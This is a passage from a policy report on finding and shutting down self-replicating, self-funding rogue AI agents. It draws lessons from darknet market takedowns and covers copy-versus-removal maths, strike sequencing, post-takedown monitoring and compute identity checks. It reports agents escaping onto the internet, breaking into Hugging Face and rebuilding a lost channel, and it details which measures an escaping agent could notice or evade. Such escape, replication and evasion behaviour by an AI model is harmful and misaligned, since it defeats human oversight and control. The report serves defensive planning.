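| Disabled a feature that stopped the operator from taking money held in escrow | 1,200 bitcoin, worth about $12 million in March 2018 |

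Police obtained at least some data on 420,000 users, including 10,000 or more home addresses, which they passed to Europol. In an announcement reposted by Dissent (2017) in *AlphaBay and Hansa taken down in coordinated operations*, Europol predicted hundreds of new investigations in Europe.

Arrests came more slowly. DutchNews.nl (2017) reported that Dutch police arrested a seller and seized about €2 million in bitcoin in the week of the closure. By the following March they had arrested a dozen of Hansa's top vendors but only one buyer, and had visited about 50 buyers at home to warn them. The DEA (2018) was also trying to identify buyers from the Hansa data. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Vendor accounts of former Hansa drug dealers shut down for good* (2018) describes another four arrests, which ended the trade of a single vendor account. Police caught the suspects in Amsterdam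 while they were logged in. These results are small compared with the 420,000 records collected, which suggests that police had far more data than they could use quickly.

It also meant letting about 27,000 illegal sales go ahead. Gert Ras, who headed the Dutch unit, argued that buyers would have made the same purchases on another market. That is probably true of most buyers, but it is a weaker defence for allowing sales of fentanyl, an opioid that can kill in tiny amounts. Hansa didn't ban it until 18 July, two days before the site closed. Police who watched a rogue agent for a month would face the same objection from anyone it robbed in the meantime.

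### Whether the takeover damaged trust

After earlier closures, dealers and buyers had moved to the next market. This time the Dutch wanted both to gather names and, in the words of Marinus Boekelo, one of the investigators, to "really damage the trust in this whole system". If users learned that police had been running the market they had fled to, they might be afraid to use any market.

Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked for this effect at Dream Market, which became the largest market after the two closures. They had copied its forum daily since 2014. During July 2017, new users rose from about 20 a day to more than 60, so many people were still willing to trade. They then looked up the usernames and encryption keys of all 220 vendors who joined in July and August in a search engine that covered several markets. Vendors prove their identity with these keys,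 so a vendor who keeps the same key can bring a reputation to a new site.

About half of the 220 vendors had come from AlphaBay, 2 percent from Hansa and 8 percent from both. The other 40 percent had no history. Of the 131 with a history, two-thirds had taken no visible precautions. The rest had changed their key (20 percent), their username (8 percent) or both (6 percent). After Hansa closed, hardly any more vendors arrived from there, while the number without a history kept growing. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of these were old vendors who had abandoned their reputations to start again. They call the results the first signs of a "game-changing police intervention".

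The small number of vendors arriving from Hansa is only weak evidence of lost trust, because Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay. It had 3,600 dealers, against perhaps 40,000 vendors on AlphaBay, so even with no loss of trust one would expect only about nine arrivals from Hansa for every 100 from AlphaBay. The actual figure was about four counting only vendors who had used Hansa alone, and 17 including those who had used both markets. The growth in vendors without a history is better evidence, but some of them may really have been new. The study also covers only the first weeks after the closures, and nobody can repeat it with the same search engine, which has shut down.

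Bradley and Stringhini, in *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches*, studied what people said about the operation on two Reddit forums. They compared it with Operation Hyperion, in which police in several countries contacted suspected users in late 2016, mostly to warn them. Hyperion drew little reaction, and the number of posts fell that week. Posts rose from 10,122 to 15,523 in the week news broke that police were involved in AlphaBay's closure.

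Before that news, 9 of the 132 comments about whether to keep trading (7 percent) came from people who planned to stop or take a break. Afterwards, that share roughly doubled to 15 percent, but about 85 percent of those who stated a plan still intended to carry on, though often only with small purchases from vendors they knew. In about 19 percent of comments on the operation's success, users judged that it had worked. Users also worried less about lost money and more about what police knew. Some reasoned that since Hansa had been the most recommended refuge from AlphaBay, the next most recommended market must be a trap too.

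Forum posts are weak evidence of behaviour. Bradley and Stringhini couldn't tell whether the people posting used the markets or meant what they wrote, and anyone who had given up trading might well have stopped posting.

Police may be able to frighten users without running a market themselves. After they announced the seizure of Monopoly Market, the number of weekly deposits at other Western markets fell by about a third, according to TRM Labs' *Deposits to Western DNMs fall by a third*. TRM Labs sells blockchain analysis to police, and it measured only the weeks after the announcement. When police later closed the Archetyp market, they released footage showing moderators' usernames. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *An archetypal drug market* describes how users then scrambled to work out who had been arrested and whether they were exposed themselves.

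### What carries over to an agent

The Hansa operation was effective against people who had to trust strangers with their money and addresses. A self-funding agent has no such users, and there is no reason to expect fear to make it stop. Police could still affect it through the parties it deals with.

Some of a rogue agent's customers might stop paying it if they learned who they were dealing with, for instance through a warning from the platform, but others wouldn't care as long as the work was good. Suppliers mostly want to be paid, so they are unlikely to turn away an agent just because it is an AI. A warning that its coins are stolen, and that an issuer may freeze them, would give a hosting company a stronger reason to refuse.

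Other copies of the agent are the closest match to Hansa's moderators. If the copies send one another money, tasks or new code, investigators who take over one of them could read its messages to find the rest, and might even send messages in its name. The Dutch officers impersonated two administrators by studying their old chats, and investigators who had copied an agent's server would have its memory and perhaps its private keys to work from. But this would not work if the copies never communicate. Investigators would also be responsible for whatever the copy did while they controlled it.

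Taking control of the place users will flee to before closing the first site should carry over better, because an agent that loses its host also has to find another. If the FBI had closed AlphaBay before the Dutch controlled Hansa, AlphaBay's users would have scattered to markets nobody was watching. For an agent, suppose investigators know of five companies that rent suitable machines for cryptocurrency without checking identities. They could ask all five to look out for the agent's software or payments from its wallets, and only then have the first host close the agent's account. Any copy that moved to one of the five would lead them to its new machine and perhaps to a wallet they hadn't known about. Nobody appears to have tried this on an agent, and it would fail if the agent found a company they hadn't asked.

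Methods like these may work only once. After the Hansa closure, forum users argued that markets should stop encrypting messages for their customers, because police had used that feature to read the messages. A surviving copy of an agent could also learn from what happened to the other copies.

### The race between copying and removal

The agent may be making copies while investigators watch. The survival condition from Qu and colleagues is that new copies start faster than defenders remove them. With assumed values for these two rates, the condition gives a rough timetable. Nobody has measured the rates for a real rogue agent, so the figures that follow are only illustrative.

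Suppose each copy makes 0.2 new copies a day, or one every five days, and investigators remove 0.1 of the copies a day. If there are N₀ copies at the start, the number after t days is

N = N₀ × e^((0.2 − 0.1) × t)

The number doubles in about 7 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.1). If investigators instead achieve a removal rate of 0.3 per day, the exponent becomes negative and the number halves in about 7 days.

To maintain a removal rate of 0.3 per copy per day, investigators would have to remove three copies a day from a family of ten but 30 a day from a family of 100. An investigation team is more likely to have a fixed capacity. If it can shut down one server a day, it can hold a family of five steady, since five copies together make one new copy a day. It would eventually eliminate a family of four, but a family of ten would outgrow it, gaining one copy a day at first and more later. Investigators who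 can reach only one server at a time therefore have a good reason to act early.

The agent also needs money to copy itself. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that starts a new copy once its savings exceed a "replication budget", so a family of copies that barely covers its costs can't grow at 0.2 a day for long. Taking part of the family's money could stop it from making new copies well before the existing ones shut down.

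### One strike on ten copies

If investigators shut down all the copies they know about at the same moment, the result depends on how many copies they have found. With ten copies, raising the chance of finding each one from 90 to 99 percent raises the chance of catching them all from 35 to 90 percent.

A single surviving copy can undo a takedown. If each copy makes 0.2 new copies a day and nobody removes any, one copy becomes ten in ln 10 ÷ 0.2 days, or about 12.

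Investigators are more likely to catch every copy if the copies share a wallet or a host. In the extreme case, they find either all ten or none, so a 90 percent chance of finding each copy is also a 90 percent chance of finding them all. Looking for something the copies have in common before the strike is therefore more useful than hunting for them separately.

A quick second strike also improves the chance of eliminating every copy. Four days after the first strike, each survivor would have grown to about two copies. If investigators again have a 90 percent chance of finding each copy, they catch both 81 percent of the time. The second strike therefore raises their chance of eliminating all ten lines of copies from 35 percent to about 83 percent. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the survivors are likely to be the copies that were hardest to find. But it shows why a team should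 save some of its court orders and staff for after the first day.

### How long to watch

Watching helps investigators only if they find copies faster than the agent makes them. The next table compares striking ten copies now with waiting a week.

| When investigators strike | Number of copies | Chance of finding each | Chance of catching all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 90% | 35% |
| After a week, at 0.2 new copies a day | 41 | 95% | 12% |
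| After a week, at 0.2 new copies a day | 41 | 99% | 66% |
| After a week, at 0.05 new copies a day | 14 | 95% | 49% |

At the faster rate, a week of watching is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of finding each copy above about 97 percent, while at the slower rate 95 percent is more than enough. Investigators should therefore first estimate how fast the agent is spreading, for example by counting first payments to new hosts. If they see none for two weeks, it is probably safe to keep looking. If they see several in a few days, they should strike using the information they have and prepare to strike again.

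The Dutch could wait because no new Hansa sites appeared while they watched, and they collected new information from the site every day. Even so, they were struggling with the paperwork within weeks. Investigators watching an agent should agree beforehand on an end date and on events that would make them act sooner, such as a large theft or a sudden transfer of most of the agent's money.

They should also act at once if the agent seems to run in only one place. Waiting is unlikely to reveal other copies, and each extra day gives the agent a chance to make one.

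### What to do first on the day

Some measures alert the agent and others don't, which largely decides the order.

| Measure | What the agent could notice |
|---|---|
| A company preserves its records or shares them with police | Nothing, if the company keeps quiet |
| The host copies a running machine | Perhaps a short pause or a gap in the machine's clock |
| The host disconnects a machine | Other copies may stop hearing from that one |
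| The model provider closes the account | Every copy's requests fail |
| An issuer freezes stablecoins | The next payment fails, and the freeze is visible on the blockchain |
| Police move coins with the private key | The balance drops |

Investigators should finish the quiet measures first. Copying a machine is the riskiest of these, as the Dutch discovered, so it makes sense to leave it until the companies involved are ready to take the remaining steps within hours.

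If every copy uses the same hosted model account, the provider should close that account first. This cuts off even the copies that investigators haven't found, and a copy without a model can't easily respond to the later steps. The hosts can then disconnect the known machines while issuers freeze the stablecoins and police move any coins they have keys for. If the copies run their own models, the hosts should first disconnect all the known machines at the same time. Issuers and police should then freeze or move the money within minutes, because an undiscovered copy may hold the same keys.

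The easiest mistake is to freeze the agent's funds too early, because an issuer can act in an hour while a court order against a host may take weeks. The agent could then discover that somebody had found its wallet while all its machines were still running. That risk may be worth taking if the agent has just stolen a large sum and is about to move it. If it is only paying for hosting, investigators can ask the issuer to prepare the freeze and hold it until the hosts can act too.

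## Checking that it has not come back

Investigators can confirm that an agent's server is off, but they can't easily tell whether another copy is running somewhere else. Police have had a similar problem after closing darknet markets. The seized site usually stayed offline, but its buyers and sellers carried on elsewhere. Criminologists call this displacement, and several studies of how long it takes show that a takedown can look successful for weeks before trade recovers.

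### Silk Road 2.0

Police closed Silk Road on 2 October 2013. By early November, former administrators and vendors had opened Silk Road 2.0, and undercover police were among them.

In *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, Soska and Christin (2015) repeatedly copied the pages of 35 markets and estimated how sales changed over time on 16 of them. Markets don't publish their sales, but many require buyers to leave feedback, so Soska and Christin counted each piece of feedback as the sale of one item at its advertised price. This gives a minimum, because someone who orders five items leaves feedback only once. They discarded absurd prices, since a vendor who runs out of stock may raise a price to millions of dollars to stop people ordering.

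In early 2013, Silk Road's sales came to about $300,000 a day. Soon after police closed it, a rival called Black Market Reloaded picked up much of this trade. Then Black Market Reloaded closed too, as did Sheep Marketplace, another market that traders had moved to. Even so, by late January 2014, less than four months after Silk Road closed, total sales were far higher than before police closed it. Soska and Christin have no sales data for the weeks around Silk Road's closure, so they can't show how far trade fell at first.

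### Operation Onymous

On 5 November 2014, in Operation Onymous, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed Silk Road 2.0 and several other markets and arrested 17 people. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) examined the operation's effect on five of the largest markets. Three of them closed: Silk Road 2.0, Cloud-Nine and an early market called Hydra (not the Russian one). Agora and Evolution survived.

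The data covered 41 weeks up to the operation and 21 weeks after it, and included 7,280 dealers. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni checked which of the dealers active shortly before the operation were later selling on Agora or Evolution:

| Where the dealer had been selling | Still selling after 4 weeks | Still selling after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that closed | 6% | 8% |
| Only on markets that survived | 75% | 81% |
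| On both | 86% | 89% |

Weekly sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that police hadn't touched. Sales then rose well above their earlier level, mostly on Evolution. Prices hardly changed, which suggests that buyers never ran short of drugs.

Trade recovered even though 92 percent of the dealers from the closed markets had apparently gone. Some had probably changed their names. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni matched names with similar spellings, so a dealer who chose a completely new name would appear to have quit. Others may have moved to smaller markets or started selling offline, while new dealers took their customers. The data came from incomplete copies of each site, made at irregular intervals, so Décary-Hétu and Giommoni relied on long-term trends instead of statistical tests.

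*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* tested the effect of such disruptions statistically on 39 markets. The number of vendor names fell by 627 after Operation Onymous, which involved police in 17 countries, and by 910 after Evolution closed in an exit scam in March 2015. The exit scam apparently drove away more vendors than the police operation did.

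### How quickly users move

ElBahrawy and colleagues used bitcoin payments instead of feedback to measure recovery. For the 24 closures they studied between 2013 and 2019, trade across all markets recovered in nine days on average, and within three days in half the cases. Five days after a closure, 85 percent of the users they would normally have expected to return were trading on another market.

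In the first week after a closure, an average of 66 percent of the users who moved went to the same market, usually one of the largest. Only 4 percent of those who moved went to more than one. Users who moved had traded about ten times as much as those who didn't (a median of $3,883, against $387), so the closures mainly deterred casual users.

The recovery times probably overstate how fast trade returns after a major closure. The average gives equal weight to AlphaBay, which handled $1.1 billion in this dataset, and House of Lions, which closed a week later having handled $1,724 in total. The closure of House of Lions could hardly have reduced total trade. The calculation also uses weekly totals smoothed over several months, so "three days" is less exact than it looks. The nine-week fall after Operation Onymous is a better guide to what happens when police close several large markets together.

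### The market after Hydra

The closure of the Russian market Hydra in April 2022 had a longer effect. Chainalysis estimated that total darknet market revenue fell from about $4.2 million a day to less than $500,000. Revenue for 2022 was about $1.5 billion, down from $3.1 billion in 2021.

Four Russian-language markets competed for Hydra's users: OMG!OMG!, Mega, BlackSprut and Kraken (unrelated to the cryptocurrency exchange). By 2024, total darknet revenue was back to about $2 billion, still roughly a third below its 2021 level. The real gap may be smaller, because Chainalysis often raises its estimates as it identifies more addresses.

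Whether this counts as a success depends on what the police were trying to achieve. Hydra hasn't returned, and the trade was still smaller two years later. But anyone could buy drugs on another Russian-language market within weeks. Investigators planning an operation against an agent should decide beforehand whether they want to stop that agent or reduce the thefts and frauds that agents like it commit.

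### Two waves of seizures

Police have also tried to stop displacement by striking twice. They targeted "booters", websites that charge a few dollars a month for denial-of-service attacks, which flood other websites or people's home connections with traffic to knock them offline. For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) worked with police during the operation, so they could record who visited the seized addresses. They also compared four separate counts of attacks around the world.

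| | First wave, December 2022 | Second wave, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11, including 9 from the first wave |
| Booters that returned | 25 | All 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks | Fell by 20–40% for at most about six weeks | No clear effect |

The seizures took the booters' domain names, but an operator who still had a working server could buy another name within hours. The new addresses attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones, but the number of attacks recovered. Customers may have moved to new booters or found other ways to attack. Anyone measuring only visits to the known booters would have thought the operation was still working long after the attacks had recovered.

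Vu and colleagues suggest that the second wave did little because the first had already driven out the less committed operators. Those who remained were also better prepared. They typically took two hours to get a site running after buying a new domain name, down from eight after the first wave, and fewer of them registered their names with American companies. The second wave was also much smaller. The two biggest booters, which claimed more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves.

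The first wave of seizures may also have been less effective than it looked. It came just before Christmas, and two of the four counts had also fallen significantly the previous Christmas, when there were no seizures. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the measured fall as an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

A second strike against an agent could work better if it came within days, before the surviving copies had adapted, since the booter operators had almost five months to adapt. Investigators would also need to seize the agent's machines or money, because an agent can do without a domain name even more easily than a booter can.

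### What seized data is worth later

Data from a closed market can lead to arrests years later. On 12 November 2026, police announced the results of Operation TorNado, which had run since May 2025 in 14 countries. Zorz (2026), in *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*, reports that police had targeted users of five markets that were already offline: Archetyp, Bohemia, Nemesis, Kingdom and Tor2Door. The United States made 132 of the arrests. Police also seized more than $234 million in cash and cryptocurrency, according to King (2026), in *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*.

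Police had already used four of the same markets to find suspects for an earlier operation, RapTor, which led to 270 arrests (Infosecurity Magazine, *Global Dark Web Sting Sees 270 Arrested*). According to Paganini (2025, *Operation RapTor led to the arrest of 270 dark web vendors and buyers*), Europol analysed data from three seized markets for RapTor and passed the results to national police forces. Police first take the market offline and then work out who was trading there, as Lahousse (2026) puts it in *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen*.

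Not all of the TorNado arrests show the value of seized data, because police also pursued people who traded on forums, in single-vendor shops and through messaging services. The number of arrests is also small. Archetyp alone had around 3,200 vendors and more than 600,000 users, according to Eurojust's *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025). Even if all 354 people arrested had used Archetyp, they would be fewer than one in 1,600 of its users. Zorz adds that new markets are still replacing closed ones, a trend Europol noted in its 2026 threat assessment.

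Investigators would find far fewer people to arrest from the data on an agent's server, but the data could help them recognise a copy of the agent. The agent's instructions, wallet addresses, passwords and code may match evidence in another case a year later. Investigators should store the data in a form that other police forces can search, and keep checking it against new cases after closing their own.

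### Why markets return, and what an agent would need

Markets come back because closing one leaves in place most of what made it possible, even if police arrest the operator. Buyers still want drugs, and experienced vendors still have drugs to sell. Both know how to use a market, and someone can earn a commission by running a new one.

A self-funding agent doesn't have thousands of people waiting to recreate it. Its clients can hire someone else, and its hosts can rent the machines to other customers. It can return only if something or someone is left to bring it back:

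- Another copy may still be running. It needs no help as long as it has money or income.
- A stored copy may survive in an online account.
- The deployer may still have the files and be willing to launch the agent again.
- An imitator may build a similar agent from a public design or a description of the first one.

Money can't restart an agent by itself, but it can keep a surviving copy going or pay for a stored one to run.

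Someone may bring a target back years after it was shut down. In August 2021, four years after police closed AlphaBay, someone using the name of its former security administrator reopened it. An agent's deployer could also wait years before restarting the agent from a saved copy of its files.

Displacement should therefore be weaker for a single agent with a private design. If investigators remove every copy and the deployer can't or won't start again, there is nothing to replace it. Displacement could be stronger for an agent built from a free template, because anybody who hears that the agent made money can launch another. New agents may outnumber the old ones if news of the takedown reveals how much the first agent earned. The market studies suggest that removing one supplier does little when others can easily enter the trade, although nobody has measured this for agents.

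An imitator is also a different target. It may behave the same way and even run the same code, but it will have its own keys, money and accounts. Its appearance doesn't mean that the first takedown failed, though the total harm may not have fallen.

Agents can also recover from a loss without human help. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, agents lost a communication channel and rebuilt it within two days. They were still running and still had a use for the channel, so closing it worked only briefly. These agents were not self-funding, and the case doesn't show that an agent could return after losing its machines. But it is a good reason to check within hours of a takedown and repeat the check daily at first.

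### Signs that an agent is still running

Before the takedown, investigators need to record how the agent normally behaves, including how often it pays its hosts, how much it earns and how many thefts or complaints it causes. Otherwise they can't tell whether a quiet week is unusual. Vu and colleagues used two years of attack records for this reason, but still had trouble separating the effect of the seizures from that of Christmas.

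After the takedown, investigators can look for these signs:

| Sign | What it would suggest | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending from known wallets | Somebody or something still has the keys | A copy with its own wallet, or one that pays in Monero |
| Activity on linked accounts, such as email, freelance, storage or model accounts | A copy or a person still has the passwords | A copy that has opened new accounts |
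| New rentals that match the old pattern of machines, software and payments | A copy has found a new host | A copy that has changed its habits, or a host that nobody asked |
| More thefts, frauds or messages of the same kind | The activity continues, whoever is behind it | An agent that earns honest fees and has no victims |

The first three signs depend on the agent keeping something from its old identity. Dealers who changed their names after Operation Onymous appeared to have retired, and a copy of the agent with a new wallet and new accounts would look just as inactive. The last sign in the table doesn't depend on identifying the agent. In the same way, counts of attacks showed that the booter trade had recovered after visits to the known sites collapsed.

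Each sign can also be a false alarm. A payment from a known wallet may come from the deployer, a thief who copied the key or another police force. Money arriving in the wallet is even weaker evidence, because a client may not know that the agent has stopped. Some of the booters' customers didn't notice the seizures. One customer's software kept sending attack requests to a seized site for about six weeks, apparently without anyone checking whether they worked. A failed login to one of the agent's closed accounts may also come from a forgotten scheduled program. Investigators should find out which machine is making the requests before they announce that the agent has returned.

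They should treat a matching rental with the same caution unless they can trace its first payment back to the old agent's money.

Investigators can also estimate how many copies they have missed by comparing two separate searches. Soska and Christin used this method, called mark and recapture, to estimate how much feedback was missing from their data. If one search finds M copies, another finds n, and m copies appear in both, then

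estimated total = n × M ÷ m

Suppose investigators find eight copies by tracing payments and six by searching hosting companies' records, and four copies appear in both lists. The estimated total is 6 × 8 ÷ 4 = 12. The two searches found ten different copies, so about two are probably missing. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and it is likely to be too low because a copy that pays in a way investigators can't trace may also use a host that keeps poor records. If the two lists share few copies, investigators should assume that they have missed a lot and delay the strike if they can.

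### How long the silence must last

A month without any sign of the agent may not show that it is gone, because a month was too short to judge the operations described above. Silk Road 2.0 opened about five weeks after Silk Road closed. Sales were still falling a month after Operation Onymous, and denial-of-service attacks were still low a month after the first wave of seizures. In all three cases, police could have declared lasting success after four weeks and soon been proved wrong.

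For an agent, the minimum wait depends on how long its money could last. Suppose investigators think they may have missed $12,000 of its funds. If a surviving copy has no income and spends $480 a day on GPUs, it will run out of money in 25 days. If it uses a hosted model and spends only $30 a day, the same money will last 400 days. A copy that earns enough to cover its costs will never run out.

Silence is useful evidence only if the monitoring would probably have noticed a surviving copy. This can be put as a formula. Let p be the chance, just after the takedown, that a copy is still running, and d the chance of noticing it in any one week. After w weeks without a sign, the chance that a copy is still running is

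p(1 − d)ʷ ÷ [p(1 − d)ʷ + 1 − p]

If there were ten copies, each with a 90 percent chance of being found, the chance p that at least one was missed is about 65 percent. The next table shows how much p falls when there is no sign of the agent.

| Weeks of silence | If monitoring has a 30% chance of noticing a copy each week | If it has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 65% |
| 4 | 31% | 60% |
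| 8 | 10% | 55% |
| 12 | 3% | 50% |

Three months of silence is strong evidence that the agent has gone only if the monitoring is good. Investigators can get a rough idea of how good it is by having a colleague rent machines the way the agent used to, without telling the team when or where, and seeing whether any of the hosting companies report it. If five such rentals go unnoticed, three months of silence is very little evidence that the agent has gone.

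The formula assumes that a surviving copy is equally easy to notice each week. A copy that multiplies becomes easier to notice, because every new copy needs a machine and somebody to pay for it. No period of silence can rule out a stored copy, but investigators can set automatic alerts on the old addresses and leave the alerts running for years at very little cost.

A report on the takedown should give the date and method of the checks along with the verdict. "No spending, logins or matching rentals in 12 weeks, with seven of nine known hosts reporting" is much more informative than "the agent has been eliminated". The team should also keep the court orders and company contacts it used the first time, so it can act within days if an alert goes off.

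## What has to be ready beforehand

Police took months or years to close each of the large darknet markets. The markets mostly stayed in one place during that time, but an agent could move within hours. Some of the slowest steps in an investigation are the same for any target, so authorities and companies can complete them before an agent escapes.

### How long investigations took

| Market | Start | Police take control | Time |
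|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | 2011 | October 2013 | About two years |
| AlphaBay | December 2016, when investigators learned of Cazes's email address | July 2017 | Seven months, plus earlier work on the case |
| Hansa | Autumn 2016 | June 2017 | About nine months |
| Hydra | Summer 2021 | April 2022 | About eight months |
| Archetyp | No public date | June 2025 | "Years", according to Europol |

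An agent can rent a new machine from many cloud companies in minutes. If it uses a hosted model, it only has to copy its own program, memory and keys. If it runs an open-weight model, it also has to download the files. Over a connection that carries one gigabit a second, a 500-gigabyte model takes about an hour:

500 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 4,000 seconds, or 67 minutes

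A connection ten times faster would cut this to under seven minutes. In practice, an agent may take longer because it needs money and a host willing to accept it.

Even an AI developer can be slow to stop agents on its own machines. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on July 8, 2026, and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company detected suspicious activity on July 19 and took its first containment measures on July 20.

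Preparation can shorten some steps more than others. Suppose investigators need 20 days to find an agent, 10 to get a court order and 3 to reach the right person at the host. The agent starts as one copy, and each copy makes 0.2 new copies a day.

| Preparation | Total time | Copies by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 days | About 735 |
| Court order and host contact take one day each | 22 days | About 81 |
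| The same, and the search takes ten days | 12 days | About 11 |

Few agents could afford 735 copies, so the first figure is unrealistic. But the table shows why draft court orders and a list of phone numbers aren't enough. Investigators also need ways to find the agent sooner, which is the main purpose of identity checks, agent identifiers and incident reports.

### Identity checks for rented computing

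In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American companies that rent out servers and storage to verify their foreign customers' identities. Their foreign resellers would have had to do the same, which matters because an agent may rent through one. According to the National Law Review, the companies would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to identify anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it.

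The proposal appears never to have become law. It was listed as unfinished in March 2025 in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and there is no sign of a final version since. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. That order only required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it "imposed" them.

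A narrower American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop such companies from getting around export restrictions by using chips remotely. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

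This rule would almost certainly miss a self-funding agent. Its threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, which a data centre would reach by providing about 760 Nvidia H200 chips at roughly 15,800 units each. An agent renting eight of these chips would use about 1 percent of the threshold, and it has no headquarters in any country.

Audits of how much computing each customer uses would have the same problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that cloud companies calculate this as

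computing used = peak speed × share of that speed in use × seconds running × number of chips

An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Eight of them running at 30 percent of that speed for 30 days would perform about 6 × 10²¹ operations. The 2023 executive order that Trump revoked required developers to report training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16,000 times as many. The audits would also produce reports only twice a year, and an agent could move repeatedly between reports.

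To catch a self-funding agent, identity checks would therefore have to cover anyone who rents a single eight-GPU server, including many small companies and university researchers. Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* reports that the Commerce Department, in its 2024 proposal, believed many hosting companies already collected the information. If so, most of the extra cost would fall on small hosts that now ask only for an email address, and an agent is most likely to use those hosts.

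Companies would have had to identify the owners behind American accounts as well as foreign ones, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection that such checks conflict with privacy rules. It also discusses having cloud companies look for unusual patterns of computing instead, but says misuse probably wouldn't stand out. An agent running a model on eight GPUs would likely look much like any small AI business.

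The strongest objection is that the agent could go elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer refused by one company can spread its computing across other companies or countries.

### Whether checks help if the agent gives a false name

Supporters of identity checks can reply that the checks are useful even if they don't stop an agent, because they can slow it down and leave evidence. For example, if each copy makes a new one every five days, and getting a false identity adds another five, investigators could stop the number of copies from growing by removing 10% of them a day instead of 20%.

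But the delay disappears if the agent can get false identities in bulk. The laundering service AudiA6 had thousands of stolen identities and accounts. In June 2025, US prosecutors said North Korean workers had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at over 100 companies. Employers usually check applicants more closely than hosting companies check customers, so a host would probably be no better at spotting false identities. An agent could also pay somebody to pass the check under their real name.

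The claim that checks leave evidence has more support. A false account still has a payment and an IP address, and two accounts that use the same stolen passport are probably linked. But both of these schemes ran for years, so the checks didn't expose them quickly.

Hosts would also have to compare records to notice someone using the same passport at several companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says its audits would probably need a way for cloud companies to share information, because customers can divide their work among several of them. Sharing would make the privacy objection more serious. As a compromise, each host could keep its own identity records and search them only when investigators are looking for a specific agent. This could shorten the search for that agent, but it wouldn't reveal agents that investigators don't already know about.

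### Identifiers for AI agents

A host could also ask whether its customer is an AI agent and who is responsible for it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls this "Know Your Agent" and recommends five checks:

- identity: who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it
- capability: which model and tools it uses
- authority: which wallets and accounts it can use, and how much it may spend
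- provenance: what evidence links its actions to somebody's instructions
- recourse: who can pause it or withdraw its permissions

The last check would be the most useful in an emergency, because investigators could call the person it names. If an agent escaped from a company, the company could cancel the agent's credentials, and every business that checked them would know to refuse it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes making such credentials compulsory for agents that take economically significant actions. Each agent would need to register as an "A-corp", a proposed kind of legal entity, and businesses dealing with it would have to check its registration. Businesses that didn't check could share liability for any harm. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields, such as finance and health care.

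No country appears to require anything like this yet. It would also be expensive at scale, because somebody would have to maintain the register and millions of businesses would have to consult it.

The proposal's obvious weakness is that a rogue agent could avoid showing credentials by posing as a person, since people shopping online would face only the checks they face today. Identifiers would therefore work best alongside identity checks for people, because the agent would then have to lie to pass either one. Identifiers would help more with an agent that had escaped with its old credentials than with one built to hide.

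### Standing contacts

Once investigators have found an agent, they need to reach a hosting company, a stablecoin issuer and perhaps an exchange within hours. Some of the contacts they need are already in place. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on computer crime with about 80 member countries, requires each member to have a contact point available day and night. Members can ask one another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days, but this doesn't shut down the machine the agent is running on.

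The EU has gone further. Its Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to name a contact for authorities, but doesn't require that contact to be available at night. Since August 2026, the EU's e-evidence regulation has also let authorities in most member states order a hosting company in another member state to hand over data directly. The company normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety or to critical infrastructure. An agent that quietly earns fees wouldn't meet the emergency test, and the orders cover only data.

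Nobody appears to have a comparable network for disconnecting an agent. The easiest improvement would be a list of people at the main hosts, model providers, exchanges and issuers who can act at any hour. Investigators should call everyone on the list every few months to check that it is current, because staff change jobs. It would also help to agree on a standard form in which investigators name the account or address, give the evidence and ask the company not to alert the customer.

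Contacts between companies matter too. Hugging Face publicly disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026, but OpenAI didn't link its own agents to the attack until 20 July. A shared channel for reporting suspicious addresses and passwords might have shortened that four-day gap.

The best argument against standing contacts is that they make it easy to bypass a judge. In the Amsterdam server case, police treated their role as simply carrying out a foreign request. The standard request should therefore separate preserving data, which a company can do immediately, from disconnecting a customer, which should require a court order or a clear breach of the company's own terms.

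### Reporting an escaped agent

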